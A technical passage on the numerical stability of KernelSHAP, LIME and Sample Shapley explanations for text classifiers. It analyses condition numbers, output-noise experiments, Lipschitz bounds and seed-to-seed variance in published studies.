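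$$Z^\top Z = \frac{1}{n} I + c\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

Summing the weights gives $c = (H_{n-1} - 1)/n$, where $H_k = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$ is the $k$-th harmonic number. The eigenvalue is $1/n$ in every direction in which the scores' changes add up to zero. In the direction of all ones, which raises every score equally, it is $1/n + nc$. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is therefore

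$$1 + n^2c = n H_{n-1} - (n-1).$$

This condition number is 2.5 for three words, 52 for 20 words and 976 for 200 words. The condition numbers of $Z$ are the square roots of these values, about 1.6, 7.2 and 31.

The growth comes entirely from the all-ones direction. KernelSHAP doesn't estimate this direction by regression, because the efficiency constraint fixes the total of the scores. Musco and Witter remove it with the projection $P = I - \frac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ and get $(ZP)^\top ZP = P/n$. Every remaining eigenvalue is $1/n$, so the condition number is 1.

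A derivation in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) makes it clearer why the condition number is 1. It subtracts the share of words present from each entry in a row, so that the row sums to zero. The rows for coalitions of any one size are then symmetric across words, and together they contribute a multiple of $P$ to the matrix. Summing these contributions over all sizes gives another multiple of $P$. This works for any weights that depend only on coalition size, not just the Shapley weights. A regression with the same constraint but different weights of this kind would also have a condition number of 1, but would give different scores.

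| Condition number | 3 words | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample Shapley, stacked identities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sample Shapley, triangular system | 4.0 | 26 | 255 |
| KernelSHAP, all coalitions, total left free | 1.6 | 7.2 | 31 |
| KernelSHAP, all coalitions, total fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### How many rows are enough?

KernelSHAP's sampled rows are less evenly balanced than the full set and may not determine a unique solution, a possibility Mayer and Wüthrich raised in *Shapley Values*. In the simplest case, two words are present in exactly the same sampled texts, so the regression determines the sum of their scores but not how that sum is divided between them.

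A draw separates two given words if it contains one without the other. With KernelSHAP's weights, the chance of this is $1/H_{n-1}$, or 28% for 20 words. A 20-word text has 190 pairs of words, and after 20 draws, up to a quarter of runs would still have at least one unseparated pair. After 40 draws, about one run in 3,000 would.

Even if the solution is unique, it can be very sensitive when there are barely more rows than unknowns. Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019), in *Double descent in the condition number*, describe this for matrices with independent random entries that average zero. For large matrices of this kind, the known limits for the singular values give

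$$\kappa \approx \frac{1 + \sqrt{r}}{|1 - \sqrt{r}|}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{unknowns}}{\text{rows}}.$$

| Rows per unknown | Condition number | Unique solution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 | no |
| 0.8 | 17.9 | no |
| 1.25 | 17.9 | yes |
| 2 | 5.8 | yes |
| 10 | 1.9 | yes |

When the number of rows equals the number of unknowns, the formula divides by zero, and the condition number of an actual matrix peaks at a very large value. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) connects this peak to larger errors in the estimated coefficients. In the experiments of *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021), the prediction error of a regression peaked in the same region as the condition number.

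The top two rows of the table show how the condition number can mislead. When a system has fewer rows than unknowns, the usual definition divides by the smallest nonzero singular value, and software picks the shortest of the infinitely many solutions. With Captum's default of 50 samples, a 200-token review has a quarter of a row per unknown. Its condition number is a reassuring 3, although the data don't constrain the scores in about 150 directions.

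For KernelSHAP, a number of rows proportional to $n \log n$ is enough to restore good conditioning with high probability. Musco and Witter prove this for a sampling scheme that draws every coalition size equally often. Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound with explicit constants in their unified framework. For 20 words, their bound implies that roughly 1,200 rows keep all the eigenvalues within 50% of their correct values with 95% confidence, so the condition number is at most 1.73. The formula above suggests that 200 rows are enough to bring it down to about 2. KernelSHAP's own sampling weights add another logarithmic factor to the bound because they make very small and very large coalitions more likely to be drawn.

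Mardaoui and Garreau also give a guarantee for LIME, but it is far too loose to use. For 20 distinct words and the default bandwidth, it requires more than $10^{80}$ altered texts. Yet in their experiments, scores computed from the default 5,000 altered texts closely matched the theoretical values.

The scores can be inaccurate even when the matrix is well conditioned. In Musco and Witter's analysis, the error also depends on $\gamma$, the squared misfit of the best linear model divided by the squared size of its fitted values, both measured after the projection. For "not very good", $\gamma$ is 0.90, so the misfit is almost as large as the fit. For an additive model with the same three scores, $\gamma$ is zero. The matrices and their condition numbers are the same for both models, but once there are enough different rows, only the non-additive model's scores change from sample to sample.

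### The LIME simulation

Tang and colleagues added noise to model outputs and found that the explanations barely changed. They offered LIME's condition number as a reason. To measure it, they generated random matrices with one column per word and 200 rows, matching the number of altered texts in their main experiment. In 500 runs with 20 words, the condition number was between 5 and 6 in 392 runs and between 6 and 7 in the other 108. With 30 and 40 words, most values were below 13. They cited a rule that a well-conditioned matrix has a condition number below 30 and concluded that LIME is relatively stable.

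The paper defines the condition number as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, but only square matrices have eigenvalues, and this matrix has 200 rows and 20 columns. The definition could refer to the singular values of $Z$ or the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$. The choice matters because the second ratio is the square of the first. Ratios of 5 and 7 would become 25 and 49, which lie on either side of the threshold.

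A rough calculation suggests that they used singular values. If each word is present in half of the texts, independently of the others, the condition number of $Z$ approaches $\sqrt{n+1}$ as the number of rows grows. With $m$ rows, the smallest singular value shrinks by a factor of about $1 - \sqrt{n/m}$, so

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sqrt{n+1}}{1 - \sqrt{n/m}}.$$

For 200 rows, this gives 6.7 for 20 words and 11.6 for 40 words. These values are close to the simulation, though slightly high for the shorter text. The eigenvalue ratio of $Z^\top Z$ would be above 21 even with unlimited rows.

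The simulated matrix also differs from the one in LIME's code. Tang and colleagues write that they used the cosine distance as the weight, which gives the most weight to the texts least like the original, whereas LIME's weights fall with distance. The simulation also leaves out the intercept that LIME's code fits. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas for the default settings, the condition number for 20 distinct words would be about 13 even with unlimited rows. This is still below 30, so the conclusion for short texts still holds.

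For 250 distinct words, the same formulas give a condition number of 42, above the threshold of 30. As in KernelSHAP, the large value comes from directions that involve the intercept and the total of the scores. All directions that only shift credit from one word to another have the same eigenvalue, so exceeding the threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking of the words is unstable. The threshold would be misleading in the same way for KernelSHAP's matrix at 200 words if one forgot the constraint.

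The simulation covers only LIME, although Tang and colleagues' conclusion about output noise extends to KernelSHAP and Sample Shapley.

### What happens at 250 words

Three of the four data sets in Tang and colleagues' study have average lengths of 10, 19 and 32 words, within or below the range of the simulation. The fourth, IMDB, is used for the paper's main plots. It contains film reviews that average 268 words, and Tang and colleagues set the length to 250. If all 250 words were different, 200 altered texts could not determine their scores. At least 50 independent combinations of the scores would remain undetermined, however small the errors in the outputs.

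Real reviews repeat words, though, and LIME needs only one score per distinct word. A 250-word review might have 150 distinct words. With 200 rows, the solution would then be unique but not stable, since the approximation above gives a condition number of about 92. The condition number crosses the threshold of 30 at around 90 distinct words, more than twice the length of the longest text that Tang and colleagues simulated. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), which tested LIME on text classifiers, warns that even 500 altered texts can be too few and recommends choosing the number separately for each data set.

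LIME's ridge penalty also helps, because it adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of $Z^\top W Z$, where $W$ holds the weights. No eigenvalue can then be zero, so the solution is always unique. With 250 distinct words, 200 rows, equal weights and the default $\lambda = 1$, the square root of the eigenvalue ratio is about 110 instead of infinite. The penalty sets the scores to zero in directions that the data don't determine. When LIME refits only a short list of words, the refit is well conditioned, but the condition number doesn't measure the stability of the step that picks the words.

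A stronger penalty would lower the condition number further, but would not necessarily make the explanation more reliable. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) studied the version of LIME for images, which hides patches instead of words. With its default bandwidth, an image with one patch hidden has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one with half of its 20 patches hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Unless the sample includes a nearly complete image, the penalty outweighs the data. The matrix to invert is then almost a multiple of the identity, with a condition number close to 1, but the scores are close to zero and their ranking still depends on the random seed. The penalty has far less influence for text because the weights are much larger, at 0.50 for a text with half its words removed.

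## Does instability come from the model or from the explanation method?

Explanations of text classifiers often change when someone slightly alters the text. Either the classifier or the explanation method could be the cause, because the alteration affects the classifier's outputs and the method then turns those outputs into scores. To find out which, Tang and colleagues added noise directly to the outputs, bypassing the classifier. The explanations hardly changed, so they concluded that the classifier was the more likely cause.

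The conclusion may well be right, but the experiment gives it little support. The experiment may not have tested the explanation methods at all, depending on whether every altered text received the same noise.

### Noise before the classifier and after it

Tang and colleagues tested LIME, KernelSHAP and Sample Shapley on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. A CNN detects patterns in short runs of words, while an LSTM processes words in order and stores information about earlier ones. They trained each classifier on IMDB film reviews, sentences from film reviews (SST-2), news items on four topics (AG's News) and questions of six types (TREC). Accuracy ranged from 81% for the LSTM on SST-2 to 97% for BERT on TREC.

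For input noise, they added normally distributed random numbers to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the classifier. For output noise, they added a random number $\varepsilon_k$ to the probability $P_k$ of each label $k$ and divided by the new total:

$$\tilde P_k = \frac{P_k + \varepsilon_k}{\sum_j (P_j + \varepsilon_j)}.$$

They used five noise levels, with variances from 0 to 0.2 for the embeddings and 0 to 1 for the probabilities, chosen so that the classifier would be about equally accurate under either kind of noise at each level.

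The paper compares the explanations with and without noise using two measures. One is Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, and the other is the overlap between the two explanations' top five words. In its example, a sentence's words rank "love", "classical", "I", "music" before a change to the input and "classical", "music", "love", "I" after it, although the label stays positive. Three of the six pairs swap, so Kendall's tau is 0.

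Kendall's tau fell clearly as input noise increased, but both measures stayed the same from the lowest level of output noise to the highest for all three explanation methods. The IMDB results were typical of all four data sets.

### When every altered text gets the same noise

The original probabilities add up to 1, so the denominator in the formula is $1 + E$, where $E$ is the sum of the noise over the labels. Suppose the program draws the noise once and uses it for every altered text. Each output $P_k$ then becomes

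$$\tilde P_k = \frac{1}{1+E}\,P_k + \frac{\varepsilon_k}{1+E},$$

with the same two constants for every text. A word's contribution is a difference between two outputs, so the added constant cancels and only the factor $1/(1+E)$ remains.

For example, if the noise is 0.3 for "positive" and −0.1 for "negative", then $1 + E$ is 1.2. An output of 0.9 becomes 1.0 and an output of 0.5 becomes 0.67, so the contribution of a word that raised the output from 0.5 to 0.9 falls from 0.40 to 0.33. Every other contribution is also divided by 1.2, so the ranking of the words cannot change.

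The same is true of the regressions, as long as they use the same altered texts as before. KernelSHAP removes the constant by subtracting the output for the empty text, and LIME's intercept absorbs it. Even a very unstable regression would therefore keep its rankings under shared noise. In the earlier example, where "very" and "good" nearly always occurred together, the condition number was 99, but the two scores would still keep their order if the regression had an intercept. So a low condition number is not needed to explain why the rankings stayed the same.

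The noise is large enough that $1 + E$ can be negative. Dividing by the total makes the new values add up to 1 but does not keep them between 0 and 1. When $1 + E$ is negative, every score changes sign and the ranking reverses. The table gives the probability that $1 + E$ is negative for a classifier with two labels. The last column gives the probability when every altered text gets its own noise instead.

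| Level | Variance on embeddings | Variance on probabilities | Shared noise: chance of reversal | Separate noise: standard error added to a Sample Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 8% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 21% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 24% | 0.28 |

If the ranking reversed in 24% of cases, the average Kendall's tau would fall to about 0.52. But a reversal makes no difference if the program ranks words by the absolute value of their scores, as *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* does with LIME. Shared noise then leaves both measures unchanged at every level.

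### When every altered text gets its own noise

Now suppose the program draws new noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every altered text, and ignore the division by the total for the moment. In each order, a word's contribution is the difference between two noisy outputs, so its noise has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. Averaging over $m$ orders reduces the standard deviation to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sigma,$$

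which is $0.28\sigma$ for Captum's default of 25 orders.

This can easily reorder words with small scores. In a long text, the noise in the difference between two scores is about $0.4\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and the scores differ by 0.02, the two words swap places 16% of the time.

Tang and colleagues used much larger noise. At their lowest level above zero, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and each score gets noise of about 0.14. If the output rises by no more than 1 in total, the scores in a 250-word review average at most 0.004, so the noise would be 35 times as large, and still more than 12 times as large with 200 orders. Kendall's tau would drop to nearly 0, and the overlap between the top five words would drop to about 2%, the overlap expected by chance. Dividing by the total would make this worse, because the total is sometimes close to zero.

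Separate noise affects KernelSHAP less than Sample Shapley because every output affects every score. For a 20-word text and 500 model calls, a direct calculation gives noise of about $0.12\sigma$ per score for KernelSHAP and $0.28\sigma$ for Sample Shapley. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would still obscure the small scores.

Tang and colleagues do not say whether they used the same noise for every text, and their paper has no link to code. Their formula labels the noise by class but not by text, which suggests that the texts shared it. The results are stronger evidence, because separate noise would have destroyed the rankings at the first level, while shared noise with absolute ranking gives exactly the flat curves they describe. They therefore probably shared the noise, in which case the flat curves follow from the algebra and would have appeared for any classifier and any text.

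### Three reasons why two explanations differ

The matrix form of Sample Shapley makes it possible to separate the causes exactly. Let the first explanation be $\hat A v$, where $\hat A$ depends on the sampled orders and $v$ lists the outputs for all coalitions. For the second explanation, the text has changed, so the outputs are $v'$. The program has drawn new orders, which give the matrix $\hat A'$, and the classifier adds random noise $\eta$ to its outputs. The difference between the two explanations is

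$$\hat A'(v' + \eta) - \hat A v = \underbrace{\hat A'(v' - v)}_{\text{input change}} + \underbrace{\hat A'\eta}_{\text{output noise}} + \underbrace{(\hat A' - \hat A)v}_{\text{sampling noise}}.$$

When the input changes, the scores change because the classifier responds differently to the new text. Exact Shapley values would usually change too, and a method that kept them fixed would be wrong. For example, if someone replaces "good" with "fine" and the classifier no longer reacts to the negation, the score of "not" should change.

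Output noise occurs only when a classifier gives different outputs for the same text. Most classifiers in these experiments are deterministic, so their output noise $\eta$ is zero unless an experimenter adds it. Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, studied random algorithms. They showed that a noiseless value function can account for the randomness, provided the function is shifted when the noise does not average zero.

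Sampling noise comes from the explanation method, since it appears even if neither the text nor the classifier changes. Output noise cannot reveal it if the program reuses the same altered texts. If the program draws new ones, sampling noise lowers agreement at every level of output noise, including level 0, and the curve is still flat.

LIME's scores also depend on settings such as the bandwidth. *S-LIME* (2021) cites earlier work that lists the choice of parameters as a source of uncertainty, alongside sampling variance and variability in the classifier.

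A better test would run the classifier on the same coalitions of the original and changed texts, using the same orders. The two explanations would then differ only by $\hat A(v' - v)$. Repeating the original explanation with new orders would measure the sampling noise alone. A fair comparison of input change and output noise would also have to match how much each changes the outputs for the altered texts. Tang and colleagues matched the classifier's accuracy, which depends only on its labels for complete texts.

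### How far a change in outputs can move the scores

Even when the change begins in the classifier, the explanation method could amplify it. Lin and colleagues derived limits on this amplification from the matrix $A$. In each row of the Shapley matrix, the positive entries add up to 1 and the negative entries to −1, so if no output changes by more than $e$, no score can change by more than $2e$. The score of "not" changes by exactly $2e$ if every output with "not" rises by $e$ and every output without it falls by $e$.

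The same limit applies to Sample Shapley with fixed orders, because each score is an average of differences between two outputs. So if a change to a text moves every output by at most 0.01, no score moves by more than 0.02. That is small for a word with a score of 0.4, but it can change the ranking of most words in a 250-word review.

Lin and colleagues then bound the length of the whole vector of score changes by $2\sqrt{n}\,e$, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. A single order can reach this bound if its outputs are alternately too high and too low. Exact Shapley values cannot change that much. The product formula in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* gives a tighter bound for them:

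$$\|\Delta\phi\| \le e\,\sqrt{2H_{n-1} + \frac{4}{n}}.$$

The matrix $U$ in that formula has perpendicular columns of length 1, so multiplying by its transpose cannot lengthen a vector. The weights on the outputs add up to $2H_{n-1}$, and the equal share of the total contributes the $4/n$. The bound is $2.7e$ instead of $8.9e$ for 20 words, and $3.5e$ instead of $31.6e$ for 250 words. One word's score can still change by $2e$, but most of the scores cannot change that much at once.

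The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, gives another bound. Here are Lin and colleagues' formulas with the values for 20 words.

| Method | Spectral norm | 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | $1/2^{n/2-1}$ | 0.002 |
| Exact Shapley value | $\sqrt{2/n}$ | 0.32 |
| One fixed order | $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos(\pi/(n+1))}$ | 1.99 |
| Deleting one word at a time | $\sqrt{n+1}$ | 4.58 |

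For 20 words, the norm of Sample Shapley's matrix lies between 0.32 and 1.99. The upper limit holds because the matrix is an average of single-order matrices, and the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. Lin and colleagues also prove that no weighting of the orders gives a lower norm than the equal weighting that the exact Shapley value uses, which sets the lower limit. The norm approaches 0.32 as the program adds orders.

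The change in model outputs that reaches the exact Shapley value's norm does not alter the ranking of words. It raises the output for the full text and lowers the output for the empty text by the same amount, which adds an equal share to every word's score. For changes that only shift credit between words, Lin and colleagues' intermediate formulas give a norm of about 0.077 for 20 words.

### Is the Banzhaf value more stable?

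The Banzhaf value gives all coalitions equal weight, and its spectral norm for 20 words is about 160 times smaller than the Shapley value's. In a related result, *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proves that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin among semivalues, a family that includes the Shapley value. The safety margin is the largest noise that is certain to leave the ranking of players intact. In that paper, the players are training examples instead of words, and the noise comes from the randomness of training.

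The Banzhaf value's advantage depends on how the outputs change. The spectral norm limits the change in the scores relative to the length of the vector of output changes, which has $2^n$ entries. If all 1,048,576 outputs for a 20-word text change by 0.01, that vector has a length of 10.24. Multiplying this length by each method's spectral norm gives a bound of 0.020 on the change in the Banzhaf scores and 3.2 on the change in the Shapley scores. The tighter bound above reduces the Shapley figure to 0.027. So when every output can change by up to 0.01, the Shapley value is at most about a third more sensitive than the Banzhaf value.

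Independent noise affects the Banzhaf value much less than the Shapley value, because the Banzhaf value averages over about a million outputs with equal weight. The Shapley value gives the full and empty texts a weight of 1/20 each, so noise in those two outputs does not average out. The noise in an exact score would be about $0.10\sigma$ for the Shapley value and $0.002\sigma$ for the Banzhaf value. But people don't run the model on a million altered texts to explain a sentence, and Wang and Jia point out that users usually have to estimate these values from a limited sample.

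Banzhaf scores also do not generally add up to the model's output. In the earlier "not half bad" example, each word of the idiom has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the values total 3/4 instead of 1.

Lin and colleagues also report that LIME's default settings for text make it nearly identical to the Banzhaf value, but this does not seem true of LIME as people run it. They calculate a weight of 0.997 for a text with half its words removed. The public code assigns that text a weight of 0.50 and also samples the coalitions unevenly.

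### From a changed text to changed scores

Bounds on the outputs are useful only if something limits how much the outputs change. Lin and colleagues assume that the classifier is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If a fixed filler replaces the missing words, the same limit holds for every coalition. Their Theorem 1 combines this with the bound on the scores:

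$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\| \le 2\sqrt{n}\,L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs. The bound also holds if the method averages over fillers drawn independently of the remaining words. If the method instead chooses fillers to fit the remaining words, changing a word also affects the fillers, and the constant $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest size of an output and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of fillers changes with those words.

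For text, the distance has to be between embeddings. The theorem covers adding noise to embeddings and replacing one word with another, but it doesn't directly cover inserting or deleting a word, which changes the number of scores.

Theorem 2 deals with a change of classifier:

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\| \le 2\sqrt{n}\,\|f - f'\|_\infty.$$

The last factor is the largest difference between the two classifiers' outputs. If a compressed copy's output is always within 0.01 of the original classifier's, no word's score changes by more than 0.02. With a fixed filler, the 0.01 limit must also hold on strange texts full of mask tokens. Two classifiers that agree on every real review can disagree on those texts and so have very different explanations. If the method fills gaps only with realistic words, agreement on realistic texts is enough. A corollary adds the two bounds to cover simultaneous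 changes to the text and the classifier.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial classifiers and two features that are always equal. One classifier relies on the first feature and the other on the second, so they give the same outputs on all real data. Filling in missing features with realistic values gave both classifiers nearly the same scores, while using a fixed value gave them different scores.

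They call their bounds "overly conservative" in many cases, and a calculation for Tang and colleagues' experiment shows how loose Theorem 1 can be. BERT's base version represents each piece of text with 768 numbers. Adding noise with a variance of 0.2 to each number for 250 pieces gives a noise vector with a typical length of about 196. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem is informative only if $L$ is below about 0.005. A local bound, valid only near the text in question, could be much tighter.

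### Smoother models have steadier explanations

Theorem 1 suggests that a classifier with a smaller $L$ should have more stable explanations. Lin and colleagues tested this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training that tends to lower $L$. They trained networks with different amounts of weight decay on a table of wine measurements and on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Then they added small random changes to the inputs and compared the Shapley values before and after.

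The wine experiment used all $2^{11}$ subsets of the 11 features, so the choice of subsets added no sampling noise. The MNIST experiment estimated the scores from 10,000 random subsets. On both data sets, more weight decay led to smaller changes in the scores at every size of input change tested. Trends were similar on the other two image data sets. Accuracy barely changed except on Imagenette, where strong weight decay lowered it.

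Lin and colleagues found similar results on the wine and MNIST data when they used correlations, which do not depend on the overall size of the scores. This suggests that smaller scores alone do not explain why the changes were smaller for smoother classifiers. Because the explanation method stayed the same while the classifier changed, this is more direct evidence for the classifier's role than Tang and colleagues' experiment, although none of the data were text. Lin and colleagues conclude that the stability of explanations "in some sense reduces to model robustness".

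Their artificial data also offer a simple way to separate sampling noise from the effect of changing the input. They plotted the largest change in the scores against the size of the input change. With randomly sampled fillers, the line did not start at zero, because two explanations of the same input differed. The starting point fell as they drew more fillers, but the slope stayed the same. With a fixed filler, the line started at zero.

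### Text studies that hold one source fixed

Later studies of text classifiers have separated some of these sources, though mostly for methods other than Sample Shapley. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explained predictions by deleting one word at a time, which adds no sampling noise. They gave six models the same texts with the same edits and recorded how often the top-ranked word changed. It changed in 47% of cases for BERT and the similar RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for four larger models from the Qwen and Llama families.

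The explanation method was identical throughout, so the gap must come from the models' outputs. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the label stayed the same, with a rate of 47% for BERT and between 7.5% and 13.3% for the larger models. Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for the BERT-type models and 20% for the others, while replacing words with synonyms changed it in 3% or less for both groups.

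Part of the gap could come from how the study handles ties. If a model is so confident that deleting any single word leaves its probability at 1.00, all the words score about zero. The study breaks exact ties in favor of the leftmost word, so the top word could stay the same even though the explanation contains no information. Zhang and colleagues mention the concern about very confident models, but keeping only the cases with unchanged labels does not rule it out. The models also differ in both size and design, so the experiment cannot show which of the two matters.

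The explanation method also affected stability. On 180 examples with BERT, the top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with single-word deletion. Single-word deletion was more stable than LIME here, even though it has the highest spectral norm in the table above.

Rerunning an explanation method on the same text gives a baseline for sampling noise. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* includes this baseline for LIME, with 4,500 altered texts per film review. For BERT, 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five when LIME ran again on the same review. The figure was 80% after random word replacements and 72% after replacements chosen to disturb the explanation. Most of the disagreement after random replacements therefore also occurred when the review was unchanged.

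Short texts gave a different result. In a collection of texts that averaged 11 words, the overlap for BERT's top two words was 87% on a rerun and 75% after random replacements. The procedure could replace up to three words in a text, which is a larger share of a short text than of a long one. LIME also needs fewer samples for a short text, so there is less sampling noise.

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested separately whether explanations stay stable across reruns and when the text changes slightly. A version of SHAP that groups words in a fixed way gave identical explanations on every rerun for two deterministic detectors. LIME's explanations varied because it drew new altered texts each time. The methods differed less when the documents were changed slightly, so perfect agreement between reruns doesn't guarantee stability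 when the text changes.

*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) uses gradients instead of LIME in order to measure instability in the model rather than in the explanation method. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each word's embedding. The paper tests five language models with seven kinds of noise. Realistic changes such as typing errors and synonyms had little effect on the explanations, but replacing words with mask tokens changed them drastically.

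Shapley methods that use mask tokens as filler run the classifier almost entirely on partly masked texts. A classifier may handle ordinary edits well and still respond erratically to a review with half its words masked. The instability then depends on both the classifier and the choice of filler. Running the same classifier with different fillers, but the same orders for adding words, would help separate their effects.

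## How much do the scores change from one random seed to the next?

Yang and colleagues measured sampling noise for two BERT classifiers by rerunning the same explanations and changing only the random seed. One classifier labels Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The other labels pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They explained 500 texts from each dataset, using five seeds per text, with Captum's versions of KernelSHAP and Sample Shapley. For each pair of runs, they computed Spearman's coefficient and counted how many of the top five words the runs shared.

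| Method | Yelp: Spearman | Yelp: shared top 5 | Yelp: seconds | MNLI: Spearman | MNLI: shared top 5 | MNLI: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
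| Sample Shapley, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

With 200 samples, two KernelSHAP runs on the same review share about one of their top five words. Yang and colleagues regard a coefficient above 0.40 as moderate agreement, and on Yelp the coefficient is still just below that with 2,000 samples. Agreement was lower for longer texts in both collections and had already dropped clearly at 20 tokens.

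With 8,000 samples, KernelSHAP's top five words overlapped more from seed to seed than Sample Shapley's did, but on Yelp its full ranking was less stable. The difference probably comes from how noise affects each word's score. In Sample Shapley, the noise in a word's score depends on how much that word's own contributions vary, so a word that hardly affects the output gets nearly the same score every time. In KernelSHAP, the linear model's imperfect fit adds noise to every score, which changes the order of the many unimportant words.

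### The same computing time

Sample Shapley and KernelSHAP should be compared by running time, not sample count, because each of Sample Shapley's 25 samples is a whole ordering of the features and takes many model calls. On Yelp, KernelSHAP made 60 to 65 calls per second in its longer runs. At that speed, Sample Shapley's 184 seconds correspond to about 11,000 to 12,000 calls, so the fair comparison is with KernelSHAP at 8,000 samples or more.

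A simple model of sampling noise allows a rough comparison at equal time. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the exact scores across the words of a text, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of a word's contribution. With $m$ orders, the correlation between two runs is about

$$\rho(m) = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}.$$

Sample Shapley's correlation of 0.84 between runs on Yelp implies that $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is about 4.8. Given this ratio, the model predicts a correlation with a 25-order run of 0.50 for a run with two orders and 0.66 for a run with five. Yang and colleagues measured 0.52 and 0.69 on a separate set of reviews. Raising the correlation between runs to 0.95 would take about 90 orders on Yelp and 160 on MNLI.

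If KernelSHAP's noise also shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, giving it as much time as Sample Shapley would raise its agreement between seeds to about 0.72 on Yelp, against 0.84 for Sample Shapley. On MNLI it would reach about 0.82, against 0.75, so neither method is always more stable. Sample Shapley might lead on Yelp because reviews usually contain several sentences, and it has an advantage when parts of a text do not interact.

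### Did the padding count as words?

Sample Shapley took 128 seconds on MNLI, much longer than expected. A pair of sentences typically has a few dozen tokens, so 25 orders should take about 1,000 calls, or roughly ten seconds at KernelSHAP's speed. For both collections, the timings imply between 440 and 500 calls per order, regardless of the text's length.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and programs often pad shorter texts to a fixed length. Captum's KernelSHAP code treats every input position as a separate feature unless the user supplies a mask that groups them. Most likely, both methods scored the padding as if it were text. This is an inference from the running times, and it assumes that a model call took about equally long in both methods.

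The padding would have affected the two methods differently. Replacing padding with padding changes nothing, so in Sample Shapley those positions contribute zero in every order. They add computation time but do not affect the other words' scores. KernelSHAP has to estimate a coefficient for each of them. With 200 samples, a 30-token text would have 0.4 rows per unknown with padding, instead of nearly seven without it. KernelSHAP may therefore be much more stable on short texts than it appears in the table, provided the user masks the padding.

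### A spike in the squared error

Yang and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the scores from two runs. For KernelSHAP on Yelp, it was 0.00 with 25 samples, 0.82 with 200 and 0.03 with 2,000. More sampling should reduce the noise, so the jump at 200 needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is that the noise in a regression peaks when the number of rows is close to the number of unknowns. Captum's KernelSHAP can show this peak because its regression has no penalty. It gives the full and empty texts a weight of 1,000,000 and every other text a weight of 1, then fits them with a routine that, according to scikit-learn's *Linear Models* page, minimises the plain sum of squared residuals. For matrices with independent random entries, the noise in the solution is proportional to $m/(n-m)$ when the $m$ rows are fewer than the $n$ unknowns, and to $n/(m-n)$ when there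 are more rows than unknowns. KernelSHAP's rows don't quite meet the independence assumption, so the formula is only a guide. The table compares the measurements with the formula's values for 512 unknowns, multiplied by 0.1 to match the scale of the MNLI results.

| KernelSHAP samples | Formula, 512 unknowns | MNLI, between runs | Yelp, between runs | MNLI, from Sample Shapley | Yelp, from Sample Shapley |
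|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 200 | 0.064 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.077 | 0.058 |
| 2,000 | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

A peak in the error around 512 samples accounts for the results on both Yelp and MNLI. Of the four sample counts (25, 200, 2,000 and 8,000), 200 gives the highest error on both collections. If the peak came where the number of samples matched the number of tokens, the Yelp result would fit reviews of about 200 tokens, though Yang and colleagues do not give the review lengths. But the MNLI texts have only a few dozen tokens, so their error should have peaked near 25 samples. The formula closely fits all four MNLI values and three of the four Yelp values.

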